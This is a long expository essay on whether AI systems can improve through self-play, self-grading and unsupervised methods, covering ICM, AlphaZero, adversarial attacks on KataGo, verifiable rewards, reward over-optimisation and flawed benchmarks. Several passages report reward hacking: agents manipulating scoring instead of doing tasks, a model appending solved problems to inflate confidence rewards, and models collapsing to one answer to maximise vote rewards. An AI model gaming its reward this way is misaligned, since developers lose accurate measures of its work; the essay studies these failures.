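Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement than consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that a model can predict from one another. Suppose that the task is to mark solutions to school mathematics problems as true or false. If the model has learned what correct arithmetic looks like, a set of correct labels should make the remaining ones easy for it to guess. The method gives a set D of labelled examples the score

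U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

where P(yᵢ | …) is the probability that the model gives to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, I(D) counts contradictions among the labels, and α sets the balance between the two. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, for instance. They are needed because a set in which every label is "true" would also be very easy to predict.

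Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the search works step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or return to a labelled one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, choose the consistent combination of labels with the best score.
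4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks for larger drops and as the search goes on.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally train the model on the labels.

On the mathematics task, a model trained on ICM's labels was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Another task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, with the majority vote of four people taken as the correct answer. ICM's labels led to 68.0% accuracy on this task, and labels from individual human annotators led to 65.5%. ICM did best relative to people at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. It reached about 80%, the same as training on the correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

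Wen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as an assistant trained with the company's human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's models rather than from users, so they are weaker evidence than the test accuracies.

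ICM did no better than guessing on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. Wen and colleagues explain that the concept was not "salient", meaning that it played no part in how the model understood the quality of a poem. The model could surely recognise the word "sun", but it had no evidence that this reader cared about it, and could not find any by searching through its own judgements.

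Other researchers soon found that simpler methods can achieve much of ICM's success. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed models a few examples with random labels. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between a model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones, which suggests that the examples mostly help the model recognise the task. Reusing the model's own predictions as examples and removing contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap.

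When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels began to outperform the label-free methods. It improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or fell nearly to the level of guessing. The model probably learns something new from a large set of correct labels. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

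They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The rule for contradictions depended on the correct labels, because it required all the false answers to a question to receive the same label. A model that recognised one answer as false could therefore label the other false answers correctly without knowing anything about them. When they ran the published ICM code on two of the other datasets, they couldn't reproduce the original results. On one, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with the correct labels could have stopped the search at its peak, but the method is meant for people without them.

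In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several label-free methods on harder datasets. They included a method related to ICM that needs less compute, but not ICM itself. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics.

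A theoretical account, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), helps explain this mixed record. It shows that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. It also classes the procedure as a whole as semi-supervised, because the search uses no labels but starts from a model that learned from outside data during pretraining.

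### How much a few observations can settle

Yudkowsky thinks that knowledge requires contact with the world, but that a strong reasoner would need very little of it. In his short story "That Alien Message", a civilisation of unusually able people receives coded pictures from outside its universe, one every ten years, and works out the physics of the world that sent them. The people represent an AI, and the slow senders represent us. He adds that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

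The arithmetic partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. One bit of evidence can rule out half of a set of equally likely hypotheses, so twenty bits can pick out one in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and a single photograph contains millions of bits. But as he acknowledges, repeated bits and bits unrelated to the question add nothing.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that a few frames would leave too many theories standing. The frames show an apple accelerating downwards at a constant rate. Perhaps a huge unseen mass is attracting it. Perhaps the ground pulls equally on everything, or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the same evidence fits several theories, and thinking harder about it cannot show which is true. General relativity itself implies that nobody could rule out the spaceship just by watching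 an apple fall in a small closed room.

More video of the same kind would not help much, because frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000. Watching two apples side by side could even mislead the reasoner. Their attraction is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze, so it would look as though masses don't attract at all. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. To test whether the sun bends light as Einstein predicted, astronomers had to photograph stars during an eclipse.

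A reasoner could choose the simplest theory that fits. In this case, according to titotal, a constant pull is simpler than an enormous planet that the camera can't see, so the reasoner would choose wrongly. titotal illustrates the danger with two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, and reveals near the end that software containing neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's had generated both.

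Yudkowsky wrote that general relativity would be one hypothesis among others, "perhaps not the dominant" one, whereas titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner could deduce it. The weaker claim may be right, but a reasoner can't yet rely on a theory that is only one of several candidates. In Yudkowsky's story, the characters still have two theories after years of analyzing the first picture, and they use the second picture to choose between them. So a better reasoner might need far fewer observations than human scientists did, but it would still need the ones that distinguish between its remaining theories.

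### Questions that computation settles

Some valuable questions can be answered without observation once someone has stated them precisely. Wei gives an example from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It searches for the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check whether the eleven overlap and how large the outer one is, so AlphaEvolve can try a vast number of arrangements without human feedback. Wei points out that it doesn't matter here if the system does badly on new problems, a common worry in machine learning, because people only want the answer to this one. That answer can be useful even though it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

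But a program checks only the claim it was written to check. It can confirm that eleven hexagons fit inside an outer hexagon smaller than the previous record. Showing that no smaller hexagon would do requires a proof, because that claim covers every possible arrangement. In practical work, it can also be hard to state exactly what should be checked. Someone who commissions an app may find that writing an exact specification takes as much effort as writing the app.

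Many practical questions also combine calculation with facts about the world. A program can confirm that a delivery company's new route visits every address and is shorter than the old one, but whether the van finishes sooner depends partly on roadworks that may not be on the map.

### Where the two views conflict

Most of these arguments limit the need for outside evidence without denying it. Developers don't need to label thousands of sums for a model that learned arithmetic from its training text, or run an experiment to find out whether eleven hexagons fit inside a larger one.

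The conflict is over the suggestion by Burns and colleagues that external ground truth may not be necessary. If this means that people don't have to label every new task, the results of Wen and colleagues support it for tasks whose central concept the model already has, subject to the reservations about reproducing those results. If it means that agreement among a model's beliefs can show that they are true, it contradicts Vogel's fuel gauge argument, and the experiments count against it. Sorting film reviews by "Banana" and "Shed" passed the consistency test as well as sorting them correctly would have, and the researchers could tell the difference only because they had the correct answers.

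People most want these methods for questions where nobody has such answers. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. Developers couldn't test a detector on real examples of such lawbreaking beforehand, and if it was tracking something else, they might not find out until it had missed a case that did serious harm.

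## Why practice improves skill without validating the score

Suppose a runner trains with a stopwatch that runs 5% slow. Over a season her times come down because she is getting faster. But the watch shows 19 minutes for every 20 she runs, and no amount of training with it will reveal the error. She will find out when an official clock times her first race.

When an AI system practices, training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This raises the score, and if the score is a good measure of the skill, the skill improves too. But training doesn't test whether the score is a good measure, so a rising score is no evidence that it is.

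### Learning from the rules of a game

In chess, nobody needs to ask whether checkmate is a good measure of winning. That makes board games the best place to see what practice can do by itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from random moves. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Training repeats four steps:

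1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often. How often it tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** It uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. **Result.** The rules give the final position a score z of −1, 0 or +1.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

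(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network predicted 0.8 and then lost the game, the term is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24, but after a win it is 0.04. The sum over moves pulls the network's probabilities towards those the search produced, so that the next search starts from better guesses. The last term keeps the parameters small.

Much of the training signal comes from the program itself, since the network guides the search and the search then trains the network. Only z, the game's result, is independent of the network's predictions. If the program trained on v, the network's predicted result, instead of z, nothing would correct a network that gave high values to losing positions.

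AlphaZero needs no outside data because the rules of the game define winning, as they did for TD-Gammon. No discovery about the world could show that a checkmated player had really won, and the program can generate as many games as its computers can play using only the rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program with a hand-built scoring function, after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest, although it examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

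### What self-play left untested

The rules determine who won each game, but not whether the network's predictions are right in positions its games rarely reach. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such positions in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own turns in these games, and used KataGo's network to predict replies when searching for moves.

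The first adversary exploited the way KataGo passed. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then usually agree which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo had trained under computer rules that score the board as it stands. It would pass while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in its territory, the adversary would pass too, and KataGo would lose the territory. A human player might well call this a technicality, but it shows that even in a game someone has to choose the rules, and that those rules can differ from what people mean by playing well.

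Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo playing well above the level of the best humans. For most of a typical game, KataGo predicted that it would win with more than 99% confidence, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

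Yet the adversary is bad at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so these results don't rank the players in a single order of skill. A Go expert on the research team learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help.

Every result in KataGo's self-play was correct under its rules, but the network drew wrong conclusions from those results. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on attacks on KataGo, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too few examples to learn them well. Because both players in self-play are the same program, neither is likely to steer the game towards a weakness they share.

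KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, it used a slightly different ring attack to win 47% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

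Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly:

- **More practice with known attacks.** By May 2024 KataGo had trained on many more ring positions. A new adversary still won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- **An arms race.** The researchers alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker won 42% of games at the same search setting.
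- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It lost 78% of games to an adversary that they adapted to it.

These repairs did make attacks harder. One new adversary, for example, beat the arms-race defender in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs did better, cutting the ring attack's average success rate from about 70% to 24%. That is a large improvement against a known attack, but Tseng and colleagues repeatedly found that known attacks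 are easier to defend against than new ones.

They also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions did not change when the repetition rule did. The rule makes no difference in nearly all positions, so self-play had given the network little training on when it matters.

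None of this required information from outside Go. The adversaries' games ran on computers under the same rules as self-play. KataGo needed a different opponent, and an exact check could still score the games. In a game, practice is limited because the program collects scores only for positions its own play reaches, even though those scores are correct.

### Practice with known answers

Language models have no rulebook that defines a good answer, but many questions in mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses these questions for practice. The model writes out some reasoning and a final answer y, and a program compares y with the known answer y\*. In the simplest version the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and training adjusts the model to maximise the average reward:

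J = E[r(y, y\*)]

Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning, which makes training on a very large scale practical. But it also means that flawed reasoning earns the same reward as sound reasoning when it happens to reach the right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2. A varied set of problems will usually penalise a bad method like this, but only if it includes some where the method fails.

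RLVR also needs a supply of problems with answers, and people have usually written them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write its own. They used Python, a programming language, to find the answers. Suppose the model writes a program that reverses a word and keeps every other letter, and proposes "planet" as the input. Python runs the program and returns "tnl". The model can then practise on three kinds of problem:

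- **Deduction:** given the program and "planet", predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and "tnl", find an input that produces it. "Lanet" in lower case is also correct, because Python runs the proposed input and compares the outputs.
- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

The system accepts a problem only if its program runs without an error, doesn't use certain risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The model earns rewards for both solving and setting problems. If it solves a problem on a fraction q of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is 1 − q, except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. So a problem it solves on two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This steers the model towards setting problems that are hard for it but not impossible.

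The version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on average across six mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average of 50.4% was 1.8 percentage points above the best earlier model of its size that had trained in a similar way on problems chosen by people. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since the base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. With a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B, the overall gain was 3.2 points. The benefit of code practice for mathematics could be detected only with benchmarks that had human-made answer keys, not from the rewards during training.

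Absolute Zero relies on evidence from outside the model, because Python determines the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested how much this matters by training models in a similar way, with and without a check that proposed programs run. Removing the check led to irreversible collapse under every reward design, including those that still used real answers for part of the reward. The same thing happened in a small artificial programming language built to rule out explanations specific to Python. So grading answers correctly isn't enough if nothing keeps meaningless problems out of the training set.

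Running a program in Python, however, shows only what the program returns. It doesn't check the descriptions that come with the induction problems, and Zhao and colleagues placed no restrictions on them, so a wrong description still becomes part of the problem. It also doesn't show whether a problem is worth practising, and the reward for setting problems measures only difficulty. The test for consistent outputs is approximate, since a program that behaves differently once in a thousand runs will almost always pass. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the Llama version occasionally wrote worrying things in its reasoning, but Python checked only the answers.

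### When a higher score means worse answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer to compare its response with. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. Those scores are a proxy for what people would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training optimises too far against such a proxy. Asking people at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold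 score rose to a peak and then fell, an effect known as *reward over-optimisation*.

One way to optimise is *best-of-n*: the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R then follows the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and for best-of-n it depends only on n:

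d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

The number α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. For reinforcement learning, the curve is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score on the best-of-n curve peaks at 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.66, roughly what picking the best of four or five would achieve. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

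It may seem obvious that an imperfect score leads to worse results, but ordinary random error wouldn't do this. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, that both follow a normal distribution, and that both average zero. Then among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold score is

proxy score × V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(noise))

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy is real. The gold score lags behind but never falls. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed means that the proxy's errors were not of this simple kind. A search for the highest scores can find unusual answers that the proxy rates far too well, much as KataGo's adversary found unusual positions.

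Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold scores that optimisation could reach. Because the gold standard was itself a model, the experiment does not show when further optimisation would start to make people like the outputs less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that a similar curve appears in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. It also notes that earlier research mostly took the proxy as given, without examining how much optimisation its training data could support.

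Unlike the runner's stopwatch, which was wrong by the same proportion all season, a reward model can be a good guide early in training and a bad one later, because training changes the answers it has to score. Gao and colleagues knew where the peak was only because they could also see the gold score.

### Exact checks with the wrong answers

An exact check avoids many of these errors, but people still have to write the tests and answer keys. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. A model changes the project's code, and tests determine whether the problem is solved. The benchmark is called "Verified" because software developers screened the problems beforehand. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test might require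 a function name that the problem description never mentions.

The percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were difficult for models, and flawed tests can make a problem look difficult. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the 500. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Flawed tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure raises it, so the score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

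FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has the same difficulty. A program can compare final answers exactly, but it will mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key is wrong. Epoch's corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If a tenth of the keys in some test were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 90%, and a model that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes in the keys. Developers who trained a model on those keys would reward it for reproducing those mistakes.

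Correct tests can also leave out most of what people care about. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied whether project maintainers would accept code that passes the tests. In a small 2025 study, an AI agent solved 38% of 18 programming tasks according to the projects' own tests, but none of its solutions was ready to use without changes. Typical problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and code that was hard to maintain. In a larger comparison in 2026, maintainers reviewed solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified and would have rejected roughly half. The agents couldn't respond to the reviews, as a human programmer would, so they might have produced acceptable code with feedback. Some agents have also tried to manipulate the scoring instead of doing the task.

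### When people can trust practised judgement

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman examined the same question in people. Klein had worked for years with experienced firefighters, who often sense what a fire will do without being able to say how they know, and Kahneman had studied how confidently people misjudge things. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions reasonably well. Most stock pickers don't, however experienced they are, because prices offer few dependable cues. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. KataGo's 99% predictions illustrate this for a machine.

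AlphaZero's self-play meets both conditions for the positions it visits often. The ring positions were just as regular, but KataGo had too little practice with them. A reward model gives plentiful feedback, but the feedback may be wrong.

Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who was known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He made his diagnosis by feeling their tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. He had long experience and clear feedback, and each new case made him more certain. He could have discovered his mistake by seeing what happened to patients whose tongues he had not touched.

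### What would show that the score is wrong?

We can ask of any score what observation would show it to be wrong. For checkmate, nothing could, because the rules of chess define it as a win. A loss to an opponent unlike the ones it trained with would count against the claim that a Go program plays well against anyone. A mathematician's independent solution that disagrees with a FrontierMath answer key would count against the key. When a score is supposed to measure something in the world and nobody can name such an observation, its steady improvement is weak evidence of progress on that thing.

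Suppose a company trains a chatbot to handle complaints, and counts a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. After training, the share of resolved complaints goes from 70% to 85%. Perhaps the chatbot has become more helpful, or perhaps more customers now give up. Either would raise the share, so counting more complaints would not show which happened. The company could find out by phoning a hundred of the customers who didn't write again and asking whether their problem was solved.

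It would have to phone customers after the training as well as before. Before training, most customers who stayed silent may have been satisfied. But training favours replies that stop people from writing, including replies that make writing seem pointless.

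## What models gain from training on their own feedback

Checking answers against outside evidence takes time, and for many questions there is no one to ask, so developers would like models to improve by marking their own answers. A pupil who reworks an old exam without the answer key often does better the second time, because she catches slips and stops wavering between two methods. She is much less likely to discover a method that nobody has shown her. Researchers disagree about how far models trained on their own feedback can get beyond correcting slips and wavering less. The training might add correct answers that the model could not reach before, or it might only make the model more consistent in answers it already gave some of the time.

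Two scores help distinguish these outcomes. *Pass@1* is the share of questions a model gets right in a single attempt, and *Pass@32* is the share for which at least one of 32 attempts is right. If training raises Pass@1 but not Pass@32, the model has probably become more consistent without reaching new answers.

### Better at recognising than at producing

To learn from its own marking, a model has to be better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this advantage precisely. Let J(f) be the average quality of a model's answers, measured against ground truth. Then let the model grade its answers and keep the ones it rates highly, and let J(f′) be the average quality of those. The *generation-verification gap* is

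gap = J(f′) − J(f).

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the gap can be. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model graded 100 model-written solutions to logic puzzles, half of them correct. It accepted 26 of the 50 correct solutions and 21 of the 50 wrong ones. About 55% of the accepted solutions were correct, compared with 50% before grading, so the gap was about five percentage points.

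Because J depends on ground truth, neither a model in a closed loop nor developers without an answer key can measure the model's gap. The gap is negative if the model rates its wrong answers above its correct ones.

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on questions of fact, where recognising the right answer takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. On sudoku, only the largest models had a clear gap, although checking a finished grid is easy for anyone who applies the rules reliably. When the researchers repeated the cycle of grading and training, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied.

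### Sharpening and its ceiling

Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* how a model can gain from this cycle without new information, through a mechanism they call *sharpening*. Suppose a model answers a question with "12" in 40% of attempts, "15" in 35% and other numbers in the rest. Training that favours its most probable answer will push it towards saying "12" every time. If 12 is correct, its accuracy on this question rises from 40% towards 100%, but if 15 is correct, it falls from 35% towards zero. Averaged over many questions, sharpening helps when the model's most probable answer is right more often than a random attempt.

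More formally, let y\*(x) be the answer to question x that the original model rates highest. Training has sharpened the model if it now gives y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, on all but a fraction ε of questions. With δ and ε at zero, the model always gives the answer that the original model rated highest. This can be a large improvement, and users no longer need to sample many answers and pick one, but the original model's ratings limit how good the answers can get. Rare answers are also hard to reinforce, because an answer with probability p turns up about once in 1/p attempts and may never be sampled during training.

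Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where such training will stop. They measure a model by its uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer, so lower values count as better. U_s is the average uncertainty of its ordinary answers (the "solver"), and U_v is that of the answers it picks after grading several (the "verifier"). Their difference is G = U_s − U_v. They assume that the difference drives the improvement of both:

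dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b), dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b), with α > β.

Here t is training time, and k and b are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Since the solver improves faster than the verifier, the difference shrinks and progress slows. The solver ends at

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − (α/(α − β)) · (G(0) − b/k).

For example, suppose b is zero and α is three times β. If the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7, the solver improves by 0.45 and the verifier by 0.15, and both stop at 0.55. Only a better verifier at the start or help from outside can improve on this result.

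The curves closely fit ten rounds of training on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini model. Over those rounds, the model's accuracy on the competition mathematics problems used for training rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. But the equations don't account for whether answers are correct. A model that became certain of its wrong answers would follow the same curve, so the predicted ceiling applies to confidence, and accuracy has to be measured separately.

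Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-chosen answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On the competition problems, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 percentage points and a small Llama model's by 3.4. On easier school problems, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and the Llama model lost 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 scored 91% on those easier problems, and the two small models had already reached about 89% without it. Outside feedback seems to add little when its source is hardly more accurate than the model.

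### Correcting an answer on the spot

A model can also use its own feedback without any training, by reviewing an answer and trying again. Several early papers reported gains from this. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing an answer that was already right. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics problems. Without them, two rounds of review lowered its accuracy to 74.7%, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

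Training can improve a model's ability to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues rewarded a Gemini model for revisions that ended in the correct answer. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 11.2 percentage points. After training, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The trained model revises its answers without help, but it learned to do so from problems with known answers.

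Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters could improve their answers using their own hints. When a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked it to write a hint that didn't give the answer away. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points, and some of that may be luck, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong and a second attempt sometimes succeeds without help. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

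Writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is a separate skill, so Igitkhanian and Arakelyan go too far when they infer that a model that fails with the answer in view would also fail without it. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the Gemma model criticised and revised its solutions to 100 easy puzzles without seeing any answers. One round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 correct ones. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family spoiled nearly as many as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles.

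### Votes and confidence as rewards

In 2025 researchers began to use a model's agreement with itself as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have a model answer a question many times, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every attempt that matches it. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and eight attempts give 12, 12, 12, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 15. The vote picks 12, so three wrong attempts are rewarded and the correct one is not. The other four attempts are also wrong and get no reward, so half of the attempts are still rewarded as they would be with the answer key.

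This more than doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on a 30-problem competition from 2024. The trained model scored about 40%, beating the original model's majority vote. A single round of sharpening towards that vote could not have beaten it. But the model's votes change during training, so a correct answer that starts in second place can later get the most votes.

The vote may not explain all of the gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded the same model at random, and its score on another mathematics test rose by 21 percentage points. Rewards based on true answers raised it by 29 points. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Apparently almost any training of this kind brings out habits that the Qwen model already had, so a large gain with that model is weak evidence that a reward carries information.

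*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Xuandong Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses confidence instead of votes. It rewards a model for concentrating its probability on few possible next tokens. Intuitor roughly matched training with true answers on mathematics and transferred better to programming. But when the researchers scored confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the model in training learned to append a problem it had already solved to its answer, because the easy extra text raised its average confidence.

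Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that majority-vote training at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. After long training, accuracy suddenly collapsed because the model had learned to give the same final answer to every question. A model that always answers "1" gets the highest possible reward because its answers always match. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that with several internal rewards, including confidence, accuracy rose early on but later fell below its starting level. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

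Later work has tried to improve these rewards. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) kept the majority vote but gave slightly more reward to majority answers in which the model's uncertainty varied widely over the whole text and changed smoothly from one part to the next. After training on 30 competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 percentage points higher across four tests than with the vote alone. They consider their strongest evidence to be a different experiment, which used the same kind of preference to choose among solutions that an answer key had already marked correct. It gained 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.4. They also found that on 300 hard questions, the same model's most common answer out of up to eight was right only 26% of the time.

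### Knights, knaves and a final round with true answers

Qi and colleagues tested closed loops on puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Anna says "Ben and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so her statement is false and Ben must be a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and a program can check an answer against it.

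In the basic version of the loop, the model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and grades each of them 16 times. A solution counts as good if at least 60% of the grades approve it and as bad if at least 60% reject it, and the model ignores the rest. Training then makes the good solutions more probable and the bad ones less so. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with true answers in place of the model's grades. In most runs the training puzzles involved two or three people, while the test puzzles involved two to eight. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored as follows:

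| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own grades | 40.7% |
| One round with its own grades and revisions | 42.2% |
| Three rounds with its own grades | 44.1% |
| Own grades on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 44.8% |
| One round with true answers | 46.6% |
| Own grades on easy puzzles, then true answers on harder ones | 53.3% |
| True answers in both rounds | 53.3% |

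Training on its own grades clearly helped the model, but the gains stopped while true answers could still improve it substantially. After one round with its own grades, a second such round on the same puzzles brought the model to 43.3% at best, while a round with true answers brought it to 53.2%. In the last two rows, a first round with the model's own grades prepared it for true answers as well as a first round with true answers did, so developers might be able to save their answer keys for the later stages.

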